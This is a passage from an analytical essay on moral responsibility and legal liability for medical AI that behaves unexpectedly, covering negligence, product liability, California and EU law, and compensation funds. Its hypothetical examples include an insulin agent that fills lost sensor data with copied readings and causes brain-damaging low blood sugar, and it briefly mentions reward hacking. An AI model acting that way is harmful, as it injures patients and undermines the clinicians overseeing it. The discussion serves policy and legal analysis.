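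The doctor in this case took a middle course and checked whether the advice made sense. That is better than accepting it blindly, but there is so much disagreement in this field that a doctor can find a respectable reason for many different doses. If he had not examined the woman, or had missed plain signs that she was short of fluid, he would deserve blame, just as he would if a junior colleague had suggested the dose. If he examined her and found nothing to contradict the advice, it is hard to say what he should have done differently. Smith and colleagues call this a no-win position, because a doctor is at fault if he follows bad advice or rejects good advice, but he cannot tell which he has been given. He may not even be free to ignore the program if a national body has endorsed it, the hospital has paid for it and his insurer expects him to use it.

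He might defend himself by saying that patients do better overall when doctors follow the program. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 such patients die on doctors' usual doses and 180 die on the program's. The program could be saving 30 patients and causing the deaths of 10 others, a net reduction of 20. The doctor would then be right to use it, even though the woman would be one of the 10 who died because of it.

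These figures are invented, however, and no trial has shown such a benefit for the AI Clinician. A hospital that adopted the program based only on past records could not rely on this defence. Lang and colleagues make a similar objection to anyone who says that the doctor followed the accepted standard of care, because that person is assuming the standard was good enough.

### Answering for harm without being at fault

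Suppose everyone took reasonable care. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that there is a gap in responsibility. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, sets out the reasoning. If responsibility for the harm traces back to a person, there is no gap. If it does not, nobody can properly be held responsible, and it is a mistake to demand that someone be.

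The second half of that argument is hard to accept on the family's behalf, since it implies that they are wrong to look for anyone responsible. The first half holds only if people who choose an unpredictable program are responsible for what it does, and not merely for choosing it. Another philosopher, Ezio Di Nucci, defends this claim with the example of hospital managers who let a machine divide up their budget. He argues that they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves.

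Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be fully justified and blameless even when the result is bad. Lang and colleagues add that a doctor who consults a program differs from the managers because he is using it to find out what to do, not simply handing over a task. Both replies are persuasive about blame, since a bad result doesn't make the doctor's choice a bad one if he had good reason to use the program.

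But people can be responsible in other ways. Giubilini leaves open whether there is a responsibility gap, but argues that those who deny it must mean that doctors have to answer for harm, whether or not they deserve blame for it. On that view, the doctor owes the family an explanation and perhaps an apology. If the explanation is entirely satisfactory, no penalty need follow.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener holds that a person must answer for a harm if he caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if he did everything the duty required. The argument borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason does not disappear when somebody fails to act on it. A parent who could not take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Similarly, the blameless lorry driver has failed to keep the child safe, and the next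 best thing he can do is to face the parents, tell them what happened and assure them that he had taken care. If he shrugged it off as bad luck, he would wrong them again.

David Shoemaker, whose account of responsibility Kiener opposes, holds that the driver need not answer for the accident because it reflects nothing about his judgement. Kiener presents his view as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. His view does explain why most people would think badly of a doctor who told the family that the computer chose the dose, and then walked away.

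If Kiener is right, too many parties are responsible for the woman's death, rather than too few. The doctor, the hospital and the developer all contributed to it, and all had a duty to protect patients from dangerous treatment. The practical danger is that each will wait for the others to speak to the family.

### Taking on responsibility beforehand

Lang and colleagues believe there is a gap in responsibility and propose that the people involved fill it voluntarily, by accepting responsibility for things that are not strictly their fault. They assign each task to whoever is best placed to do it. Hospitals and clinicians would explain the program's advice to patients and answer for any harm afterwards. Developers would try to anticipate the program's errors and stop them from happening again.

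Acts beyond the call of duty are normally optional, but Lang and colleagues say that refusing would be wrong in this situation, although nobody could blame the person who refused. Their main reason is that everyone chose a program they knew was opaque, and so foresaw and accepted its errors without intending them.

This is close to the view they reject, which also starts from the choice to use the program. But their version seems to need someone to accept the responsibility, so the family would get nothing from a developer that declined. An agreement made before the program goes into use would help, because it would bind the developer with an ordinary promise. Smith and colleagues also want developers, clinicians and hospitals to agree on the criteria in advance, then divide responsibility after each incident according to what each contributed. They would treat the developer as a group, since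 it may be impossible to find out which engineer's work led to a particular recommendation.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against expecting one remedy to do everything, because they think that the word "gap" covers four problems. The sepsis case could involve all of them:

| Gap | In the sepsis case | What might narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Everyone has a fair excuse for the fatal dose. | Clear standards of care, and people who know the program's limits |
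| Moral accountability | The doctor cannot explain to the family why the program recommended it. | Training, and a program whose reasoning people can follow |
| Public accountability | A public hospital cannot explain its own treatment because a private company keeps the details secret. | Disclosure as a condition of buying the program |
| Active responsibility | The engineers think that safety is the hospital's job, and the hospital thinks that it is theirs. | Named duties, with the time and authority to carry them out |

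Explanations of the program's output would help with the second problem but might do nothing for the fourth. Compensation would help the family, but they still would not know what happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore propose a condition called tracing. For each significant action of the system, at least one person involved in designing or using it must understand what it can and cannot do, and must know that others may rightly hold them to account for what it does. A hospital can check this before it switches the program on. If nobody meets the condition for unusual doses, the program should not recommend them there.

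Danaher thinks it is a mistake to close every responsibility gap. Some choices, such as which of two patients gets the only ventilator, are tragic, meaning that every option sacrifices something important. Whoever chooses may suffer for years over a decision that had no right answer. Leaving the choice to a machine could spare people that burden, provided that the machine is reliable and nobody then looks for a person to blame.

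This argument does not cover the sepsis dose, because the doctor and his patient wanted the same thing and nobody knew which dose would achieve it. But Danaher's warning about blame does apply. A hospital determined to find somebody responsible may blame the doctor because his name is on the order, whether or not he could have prevented the death.

### What the family is owed if nobody is to blame

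Blame depends on fault, so it fails if everyone took reasonable care. Three other duties can survive, and they fall on different people in different forms:

| | Doctor | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | What he saw, and why he approved the dose | Why it adopted the program, and what safeguards it used | How it tested the program, and what it knew about unusual doses |
| Repair | An apology | Practical and financial help for the family | A share of the cost |
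| Prevent a repeat | Reporting the death and what led to it | Restricting or suspending the program | Looking for the cause and warning other hospitals |

The duty to explain is easiest to defend if Kiener is right, because it never depended on fault. The doctor can explain his own decision even though he cannot explain the program's output. For a similar case, Lang and colleagues suggest that the doctor say he relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes, that this caused grave harm, and that he is sorry to have failed in his duty to protect the patient's health. An honest "we do not know why it recommended this" would also be an answer, though a poor one if the developer knows more than it has told the hospital.

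Whether anyone should compensate the family is more disputed. Kiener says that someone who must answer for a harm can still avoid blame and legal redress by showing that he took due care. But making up for a loss can also be part of the next best thing, so his account does not settle whether anyone should pay the family. Fairness is a better argument for paying them. In the invented example, the program saves 30 patients but leads to the deaths of 10 others, so patients as a group gain from a risk that gravely harms a few of them. That supports paying the family from a fund to which many people contribute, and makes it unfair to charge one doctor. Danaher suggests social insurance for serious harm that nobody anticipated, and Smith and colleagues suggest pooling the risk. Whether the law would make anyone pay is a separate question.

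Preventing a repeat depends on who can act. Lang and colleagues worry that when a system is opaque, nobody can find out why it made an error or correct it so that it avoids the next one. Retraining the sepsis program would not reliably fix the problem, because adding one death to the more than 13,000 admissions it learned from would hardly change its policy. The developer could still block this combination of doses for patients like the woman until someone understands what went wrong. The block might deny some patients a treatment that would have helped them, so it should be temporary and someone should be assigned to review it.

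If the hospital and the developer leave the program unchanged after the first death and a second patient dies in the same way, they can no longer say that nobody foresaw it. Other hospitals that use the program can still say so until someone tells them about the first death.

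## Who is legally liable when the behaviour was not foreseen?

A court can order someone to pay for a patient's injury without deciding who deserves moral blame. Patients injured by medical technology mostly rely on two kinds of claim. A negligence claim requires proof that somebody failed to take reasonable care. A strict product liability claim requires proof that a product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. Defendants can cite an AI system's unpredictability against either claim, though it often helps them less than they might expect.

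### What a defendant has to foresee

In a negligence claim, courts use foreseeability to decide whether the defendant owed the patient a duty of care, which precautions were reasonable, and whether the injury was too remote from the carelessness for the defendant to have to pay.

The test for remoteness in British courts is whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, even if nobody could have foreseen exactly how it came about. The House of Lords, then the highest court, applied this rule in Hughes v Lord Advocate in 1963. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went in, a lamp fell into the hole, and the paraffin vapour exploded and burned him badly. The boy won because the workers should have expected that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though nobody would have expected an explosion.

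Everyone who works with insulin knows that too much can cause dangerously low blood sugar. If a program gives too much because it learned a faulty rule, misread a date or sent an order twice, the developer cannot escape liability just by showing that nobody predicted that sequence of events.

The outcome can depend on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. In Doughty v Turner Manufacturing, which the English Court of Appeal decided soon after Hughes, a worker knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. A chemical reaction that nobody then knew about made the liquid erupt and burn another man. The court accepted that the injured man's employer should have guarded against splashes, but it refused to treat the eruption as a kind of splash, so he lost his claim.

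A developer would cite Doughty and describe the harm narrowly, perhaps as an overdose caused by a program an agent wrote for itself. The patient would describe it as low blood sugar caused by insulin. Her description seems more likely to succeed, because low blood sugar is the danger hospitals monitor these patients for. The developer would have a better case if an insulin agent unexpectedly ordered a scan and the patient had an allergic reaction to the dye.

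Foreseeable harm does not by itself prove negligence. The patient also has to show that a reasonable developer or hospital would have done something differently. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this test as an inequality, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if

$$B<P\times L$$

Here $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and $L$ is the size of the loss. Suppose a hospital could pay $20,000 a year for a control that stops an insulin program and calls a nurse when glucose leaves a safe range. If the control would prevent a $5 million injury that has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, the expected saving is $50,000 a year, and the hospital should have bought it.

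Courts rarely have such exact figures. But $P$ includes every cause of low blood sugar that the control would interrupt, foreseen or not, so a hospital that calls its program unpredictable strengthens the case against itself.

The patient must then prove that the precaution would have prevented her injury. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists other difficulties, including working out whom to sue, whether the error came from the data or the system, and whether anyone could have foreseen an error in the system. The rule in Hughes helps her with foreseeability but not with the other difficulties.

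### When a clinician acts on the advice

If a doctor has to approve what a program recommends (levels A1 and A2), the patient can sue over the doctor's decision. The court compares the doctor with other competent doctors in the same specialty. This usually protects a doctor who gives the standard treatment, even if the program recommended something better. A doctor who gives an unusual dose on the program's advice is in a weaker position if the patient is harmed. The law therefore gives doctors a reason to reject surprising recommendations, even when they are good.

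Jurors may be more forgiving than this suggests. Tobia and colleagues described such cases to about 2,000 people, who tended to think a doctor had acted reasonably in following an AI system's unusual advice, even when the patient was injured. Real jurors would also hear expert witnesses, and many cases settle before trial.

The legal standard for doctors may change as more of them use AI. *Augmentation or erosion* warns that a doctor who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for disregarding available information. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that refusing a system's advice is not automatically negligent, even if the system outperforms the average doctor. It judges negligence by what a human decision-maker could reasonably understand and act on in the circumstances.

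English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did, and whether that opinion is logical. Fotheringham and Smith argued in 2024 that clinicians in England would probably be solely liable for negligence. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* explains why they would struggle to pass on any of the cost. A clinician who is liable to a patient can seek a contribution from the software company under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. But the clinician would have to prove that the company was also liable for the damage, and the company may have excluded such claims by contract.

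This argument is about who is legally at fault, but someone else usually pays the damages. An NHS hospital is liable for the negligence of the staff it employs, so a hospital doctor would not normally pay personally, though she might have to answer to her regulator. English courts may soon have to consider these questions. *Augmentation or erosion* cites a September 2026 article in which Sokol reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor.

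### Proving that software is defective

American courts recognise three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a cracked valve in a pump. A design defect is present in every copy. A warning defect is the maker's failure to warn about a risk. Unanticipated AI behaviour will usually raise questions of design or warning, because the software is running as its maker released it.

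According to *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024), most states require a patient bringing a product liability claim to show that a reasonable, safer design existed and that the injury was foreseeable. Foreseeability therefore matters even though such claims are supposed not to depend on fault. Courts have also been reluctant to apply product liability to software because it is not a tangible object.

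Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving software, in medicine and elsewhere. Some of the medical cases concerned software that manages care. In Lowe v. Cerner, for example, the plaintiffs alleged that a confusing screen had led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. In other cases, a doctor had relied on software to make a decision, or the software inside a device had malfunctioned.

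Patients often lost their cases because they could not identify a specific design flaw, and showing that the software had produced an error was not enough. This requirement is a serious obstacle when even the developer cannot explain why a neural network gave a particular output.

A patient may avoid that problem by alleging a different defect. If an insulin program kept giving doses after the glucose sensor lost its signal, she could argue that the defect was the lack of a rule to stop it. A program with that rule would be the safer design, and an engineer could testify to this without knowing why the network chose the dose. The argument would not help a patient whose sepsis program recommended a plausible but harmful dose, because no simple rule would have blocked it.

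The 51 decisions are limited evidence about learned behaviour. Many concern ordinary software, and Mello and Guha found that courts did not appear to distinguish it from AI. The review also could not include disputes that settled without a written decision.

For prescription drugs and many medical devices, most American states apply the learned intermediary doctrine, under which the maker must warn the physician rather than the patient. If the developer of a sepsis program told doctors that the unusual doses it recommended were unreliable, a patient could not easily sue the developer for failing to warn her, and her doctor would have to justify following the program's advice.

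The doctrine assumes that a physician weighs the warning before treating the patient, but at level A3 nobody does so for the particular case. American courts have made exceptions for some mass vaccinations in which no doctor assessed each person, and a patient could ask for a similar exception here. A court might well also find a warning that the system "may behave unexpectedly" inadequate, because a physician would learn almost nothing from it about what to look for.

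Federal law can also block a claim. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the US Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the safety of a device that has passed the FDA's full premarket approval. In 1996, the court had refused to give the same protection to the maker of a device cleared through the less demanding 510(k) route. Most AI devices were cleared through 510(k), so their makers usually lack this protection.

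### The heart-screening case in Alabama

One case in Mello and Guha's review has attracted particular attention because it involved both doctors and a software company. In August 2015 Joshua Sampson, 29, visited a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, after his father died of an inherited heart defect. The clinic offered up to 31 tests under licence from a company called HeartWise. Clinic staff took the measurements and sent them to HeartWise's headquarters in Texas, where employees entered them into a program that marked each result normal or abnormal. His heart ultrasound was reported as normal. He died that October of a heart condition he had been born with.

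His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued the company, the clinic and its two doctors, and the trial court ruled for all of them without a trial. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), the Alabama Supreme Court revived parts of her case but not her claim that the company was negligent.

She had argued that HeartWise owed her husband a duty of care because a mistake in its report could foreseeably injure a patient. She relied on an earlier Alabama case in which a hotel vending machine had electrocuted a child. The distributor said that nobody had reported an electrical problem with its machines, but the court still left foreseeability to the jury. A court could do the same when a developer says its system has never failed in this way before.

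The Alabama justices agreed that a serious mistake in HeartWise's report could foreseeably injure a patient. The plaintiff lost because she could not connect the death to anything the company was responsible for. Under the licence, HeartWise had to supply the program, enter the data correctly and return the report, while the clinic kept the final decision about care. She accused the company of misinterpreting scans and failing to diagnose the condition, but interpretation and diagnosis were the doctors' tasks. She neither alleged nor had evidence that anyone entered the data wrongly or that the program's rules were inaccurate.

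Her own cardiologist testified that the program was built to screen people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have used it for a man of 29. The court also noted that an Alabama statute governs claims about medical care, but both sides agreed that it did not apply to HeartWise.

The clinic and the doctors had never asked the trial court to dismiss her negligence claims against them, so it had no proper basis for doing so, and the claims survived. The justices found no evidence that the report should have flagged a problem, and they did not consider whether the doctors had been careless. The judgment therefore does not support Mello and Guha's account, which is that the program wrongly classified the patient and that the case went ahead on the allegation that the doctors should have scrutinised its output.

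A fraud claim against HeartWise also survived because there was evidence that Sampson had relied partly on its website when he chose the clinic. A company's advertising can therefore expose it to liability even if nobody can prove a flaw in its software.

The program compared measurements with screening rules that a doctor had developed, so the case offers little guidance on systems that learn. But it shows that a patient can lose her claim even when the harm was foreseeable, if she blames the company for tasks that its contract assigned to the clinic.

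### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone, and it bars them from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule therefore covers hospitals and clinicians as well as developers.

The ban may change the outcome of few cases. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, found no examples of defendants who had succeeded with this defence. It mentions a failed attempt in Canada, where Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about a discount. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay the passenger about 812 Canadian dollars. The committee also noted that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims.

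Lawmakers and industry groups disagreed about evidence that an AI system's behaviour was unforeseeable. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes another committee, which expected defendants to argue that an AI system had acted unforeseeably, "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". The technology association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that courts would exclude relevant evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

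The industry groups largely got what they wanted. Amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained available, according to a later analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025). The law as passed expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The earlier committee papers, read alone, overstate what the law does.

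A developer in California cannot deny causing harm on the grounds that the agent made the decision by itself. It can still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected this kind of harm. Both arguments may depend on the same evidence about how the system learned, so judges will have to decide which argument a defendant is using that evidence to support.

The second argument has limits as well. In Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone (1983), a car left the road and hit a man in a telephone booth. The California Supreme Court held that the general character of the harm must be foreseeable, but the precise way it happens need not be. This is close to the rule in Hughes, and it would help a patient whose insulin agent caused low blood sugar in a way nobody had seen before.

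### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that companies first place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and the old rules still apply to earlier products. Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date.

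The new definition of a product includes software, so a European patient will not have to argue about whether software is tangible. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after release.

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in the text as it stood shortly before publication, includes numbered recitals that explain the lawmakers' reasons. Under recital 32, if a company designs a product that can start to behave in ways nobody expected, the company should still be liable for the harm that results. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the directive's articles. This one would make it hard for a developer to argue that people should expect surprises from a system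 that learns.

The recitals also state that life-sustaining medical devices create particularly high expectations of safety, and that a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Warning the doctor would therefore protect a developer less than it does in most American states.

The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the developer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury in ordinary use. Once the patient has established a defect, the court must also presume that it caused the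 injury if such defects typically cause injuries of that kind.

Another presumption is meant for complex technology. If the patient would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the link, even after disclosure, she needs to show only that it is likely. The recitals give machine learning and innovative medical devices as examples of such technology. She does not have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof would be excessively difficult. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

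A developer's most important defence against liability for unanticipated behaviour is to prove that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test uses the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the developer knew. For example, a company that trained an insulin program to minimise cost could not plead that its engineers did not know about reward hacking.

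The defence does not fit easily with recital 32. If the defect is described as a general ability to behave unexpectedly, the developer knew about it from the start and the defence fails. If it is described as one particular harmful behaviour, the developer may be able to show that no test available at the time would have found it. Courts will have to choose between these descriptions, much as they choose how to describe the kind of harm in negligence cases.

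Keeping control of a product also makes the defence harder to use. Under the directive, a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, and under the recitals, the state of scientific knowledge is assessed over that whole period. On that reading, a developer that can still update its agent has to follow new research after release. It cannot escape liability by showing that the defect arose after release from software or updates within its control. If continued learning substantially changes a system, the changed version counts under the recitals as placed on the market when the change happens.

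Member states may keep existing laws that deny developers the scientific-knowledge defence, so its availability may vary between countries. They may also introduce new laws of this kind for specific categories of product, if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. A country could in principle deny the defence to makers of autonomous medical systems but allow it for other software.

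A hospital may also count as a manufacturer if it builds a system for its own use, or if it substantially modifies someone else's system outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service. A hospital that retrained an insulin agent on its own records could therefore take on strict liability without intending to.

### The gap left by the withdrawn directive

The new directive leaves ordinary claims about careless treatment to national law. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people bringing claims based on fault. It would have allowed courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, to presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

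The legal scholars Duffourc and Gerke had already warned in 2023 that, even with both proposals, patients injured by some opaque medical AI systems might be unable to win a case against either the manufacturer or the health-care provider. This could happen, for example, if a doctor had good reason to trust the output and the patient could not show that the product was defective.

The article discusses drafts, so it is not a guide to current law. The presumptions in the adopted directive should help patients who sue manufacturers, but EU law gives no equivalent help to a patient who claims that a hospital supervised its AI agent badly. She depends on national rules about fault and evidence, which vary by country.

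### One injury under four sets of rules

Suppose a woman with type 1 diabetes is in hospital, where an agent adjusts her insulin within limits the hospital has set (level A3). One night her glucose sensor loses its signal for two hours. The agent writes a program to fill the gap with earlier readings, which were high, and keeps increasing her insulin. Her blood sugar falls so low that she suffers brain damage. Nobody has seen an agent do this before, and neither the developer nor the hospital has included a rule to stop dosing when the signal fails. The agent first reached the market after 9 December 2026.

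| | Whom she can sue | What she must prove | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | The hospital trust and the developer in negligence. A product claim is doubtful if the agent is only software. | A lack of reasonable care that caused a foreseeable kind of harm | Responsible doctors would support the care, or safety was somebody else's task. |
| Typical US state | The hospital, any careless staff and the developer in negligence. She can add a product claim if the court accepts software as a product. | The same for negligence. For a design defect, usually that a safer design existed | The harm was unforeseeable, the developer warned the physicians, or federal approval blocks the claim. |
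| California | The same parties | The same for negligence. For a design defect, that the design caused the injury, after which the developer may have to justify it | The same, except that nobody may say the AI acted autonomously. |
| European Union | The developer, and the maker of a defective component, without proof of fault. The hospital under national law | A defect, an injury and a link between them, with help from the presumptions | Nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. |

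In England, she could rely on Hughes to show that low blood sugar was a foreseeable kind of harm. The argument that only clinicians would be liable in negligence applies poorly here, because no clinician approved the dose. She would have a better claim that the hospital trust should not have let the agent work without a stopping rule. If the developer had sold the agent as part of an insulin pump, she could also claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes strict liability for defective goods. That Act has its own scientific knowledge defence, whose wording seems more favourable to developers because the test is what a producer of similar products might be expected to have discovered.

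In a typical American state, the plaintiff has to identify a safer design, and the missing rule would also serve as that design. She would need to read the contract between the developer and the hospital before filing her complaint. If it made the hospital responsible for the stopping rules, a court might reject her negligence claim against the developer, as the Alabama court did with HeartWise. If the system had full premarket approval from the FDA, that could also block most of her case against the developer.

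California law would stop the developer from arguing that the agent had written the program on its own initiative. The developer could still blame the hospital for running the agent without a rule for handling a lost signal. The hospital could reply that the developer should have built in such a rule. A jury might divide the fault between them.

Her position is strongest in the European Union. An agent that gives insulin on the basis of copied readings might count as an obvious malfunction, and the court would then presume a defect. It would probably also presume that the defect caused her low blood sugar, since too much insulin typically has that effect. The developer could argue that nobody knew agents might fill gaps in this way. She could answer that the defect was the missing rule, and that engineers have long known that sensors lose their signal. The hospital's carelessness would not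 reduce what the developer owes her, although the developer might recover some of the money from the hospital under national law.

A patient harmed by a small increase in a common risk would probably lose in all four places. Take the sepsis tool that raises a hospital's death rate from 20% to 21%, or from 80 deaths a year to 84. If the tool saves nobody, the probability that it caused any one of those deaths is

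$$\frac{0.21-0.20}{0.21}\approx 4.8\%$$

Courts in England and the United States normally require a family to show a probability above 50% that the tool caused the death. On these figures alone, a family could show that only if the tool had more than doubled the death rate. The European presumption would not help, because the family would still have to show that the tool was a likely cause. Unless the medical notes showed which patients had probably died because of the tool, all 84 families could sue and lose, even if everyone accepted that the tool had caused four of the deaths.

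## How should the burden be divided among developers, hospitals and clinicians?

If all 84 families in that example lose, the families bear the burden of the four deaths. Shifting that burden means choosing among the people who made, bought and used the tool. The choice should start from what each of them can learn about an unexpected behaviour and what they can do about it.

### What each party can see and change

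A developer knows which reward it used, how it prepared the records and what went wrong in testing, but it knows much less about any particular ward. If hospitals report their problems, only the developer can notice that the same odd dose has appeared in thirty hospitals, and it can correct the system for every patient at once.

A hospital knows its own patients, equipment and staff, decides how much authority an AI system gets, and can switch it off. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* gives the example of a program that recommends blood-pressure treatment and was trained mostly on data from young, healthy people. Older adults may do better with different thresholds, so a health system with mainly older patients could be liable for using the program without adjusting it, even though it did not build the program.

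A clinician may know things about a patient that are not in the record, and at levels A1 and A2 she can refuse a dose. At A3 she may not learn of the dose until the patient has had it. She also treats too few patients to notice a small rise in deaths.

### The cheapest way to prevent an injury

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to avoid it. American product liability has a similar aim, which Lawfare describes as making producers take the precautions that cost less than the damage they avert.

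Suppose 200 hospitals use an insulin agent at level A3, each for 1,000 patients a year. The agent handles lost sensor signals badly, which will seriously injure one patient per hospital every 50 years, or four patients a year across all 200. Each injury costs $2 million. The invented figures below compare three precautions, each taken alone.

| Precaution | Cost per year | Injuries prevented per year | Cost per injury prevented |
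|---|---|---|---|
| The developer adds a stopping rule for everyone and maintains it | $1.5 million | 3.6 | about $420,000 |
| Each hospital builds its own alarm for $60,000 | $12 million | 3.2 | $3.75 million |
| Clinicians spend ten minutes a day rechecking each patient's doses | $20 million | 2 | $10 million |

Only the developer's rule costs less than the injuries it prevents. A clinician who looks after 100 of these patients a year would spend about 80 hours of that year rechecking doses, and would prevent one injury in a thousand years. Rechecking would not be a sensible use of her time even if she had to pay for the injuries.

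How the burden should be divided depends on how many hospitals use the agent. If only one does, the developer's rule would cost about $83 million per injury prevented, and the hospital's alarm would be far cheaper. The rule becomes cheaper than the alarm once 23 hospitals use the agent, and it pays for itself at 42.

The answer also depends on the fault. If one hospital's laboratory sends glucose results in units that the agent does not expect, a technician there could find the problem in an afternoon, whereas the developer would have to check every customer. If a sepsis program recommends more fluid for a patient who is visibly swollen with fluid, the doctor can see the mistake in seconds. The principle therefore has to be applied separately to each kind of failure, and all three parties may have to pay for different failures of the same product.

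Lawyers like this approach for opaque systems. According to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, of work by the legal scholar Catherine Sharkey, it aims to reduce the cost of accidents, so it depends less on tracing how a system made an error. But someone still has to know which precautions are possible, and there may be nobody who does when the behaviour is new. Sharkey (2024) argues that product liability can help to produce this information while the FDA shifts its attention from approval to monitoring. Lawsuits do make documents public, but only after someone has been hurt.

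### When nobody could have prevented it

Even with the stopping rule, the agent injures 0.4 patients a year, at a cost of $800,000. If no further precaution is worth its price, making someone pay for these injuries will not prevent them, and the remaining question is who should insure against them.

A single hospital would face such an injury about once in 500 years and would then owe $2 million. The developer would face about two such injuries every five years and could cover them by adding $4 per patient to its price, which makes it the better insurer in ordinary years.

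Every hospital runs the same software, so one bad update could injure 50 patients in a week and cost $100 million, which might bankrupt the developer. Insurance works best when losses are independent, but a bad update would cause many losses at once. Protection would have to come from a larger pool, such as one that covers many developers or has government backing.

### Four ways to share the cost

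Negligence law, the main rule now, gives everyone a reason to take care and does not make defendants pay for harm that reasonable care would not have prevented. Courts look to professional norms, so the rule can also change without legislation. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* suggests that developers, hospitals and doctors could raise the standard of care themselves by testing programs in prospective trials and vetting them before use. It considers ordinary liability a better fit for a fixed program that people can inspect than for an opaque one that keeps learning. For the second kind, it is hard to write a rule that gives a developer fair warning of how often to retest. Negligence law also leaves the patient with nothing if everyone was careful, and she may discover this only after years of litigation.

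In its fullest form, strict liability would make a developer pay for any injury its system caused, without the patient having to prove a defect. This suits unanticipated behaviour because it gives developers a reason to look for such behaviour, and they might find precautions that no court would have thought to require.

The main objection to this rule is that it could drive useful systems off the market. The imaginary sepsis program saves 30 of every 1,000 patients and causes the deaths of 10 others. At $2 million a death, its developer would owe $20 million for every 1,000 patients and receive nothing from the patients it saved. Unless hospitals would pay $20,000 per patient for the program, the developer would withdraw it, and 20 more patients in every 1,000 would die. In practice the developer would owe much less, because few of the ten families could prove that the program was the cause,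 but the rule would then fail to compensate most of them.

Developer liability is easier to defend when it is limited to autonomous AI that is used properly. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* (Cestonaro, Delicati and colleagues, 2023) reviews a proposal by Abràmoff and colleagues that makers of autonomous AI accept liability when providers use it properly and for its approved purpose. Providers would still be liable for misuse and poor maintenance, and physicians would remain fully liable when using AI that only assists them. Abràmoff founded the company that makes LumineticsCore, the autonomous eye-screening system, so his proposal would place a burden on his own industry but also give it a selling point.

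Another proposal in the same review, by Chan, would treat physicians, manufacturers and hospitals as a common enterprise and hold them jointly and strictly liable. The patient could collect the full amount from any of them, and they would then divide the cost among themselves. This would help someone like the widow in the Alabama heart-screening case, who blamed the company for tasks its contract had assigned to the clinic.

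However, sharing the cost weakens each party's reason to prevent the harm. The stopping rule for the insulin agent prevents $7.2 million of injuries a year, but a developer that bears a third of the losses saves only $2.4 million. It would still build the rule for $1.5 million, but not for $3 million, even though patients and hospitals would be much better off if it did. Sharing the cost also makes a doctor strictly liable for software she cannot alter, which is hard to justify.

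The last option is a fund that pays injured patients regardless of fault. Mezrich, also in Cestonaro and colleagues' review, suggests copying the American programme for vaccine injuries, which is funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease. Florida and Virginia have similar funds for certain birth injuries. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine*, such programmes tend to compensate more people than lawsuits do, and for opaque AI they would avoid the need to establish exactly what caused an error. In Florida, however, disputes over which cases the fund covered led to duplicate litigation or left hospitals liable for physicians' errors. A flat fee would also give careless developers no reason to improve, so a fund would need to charge more to developers with worse records.

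A fund could pay all 84 sepsis families in proportion to the chance that the tool caused the death, which courts normally cannot do. That chance is 1 in 21 for each death, so each family could receive a twenty-first of $2 million, or about $95,000. The total would be $8 million, the full cost of four deaths. But somebody would first have to show that the tool had raised the death rate, which would take records from dozens of hospitals. The fund might be able to show this if it required its members to supply those records.

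### What each group wanted in late 2026

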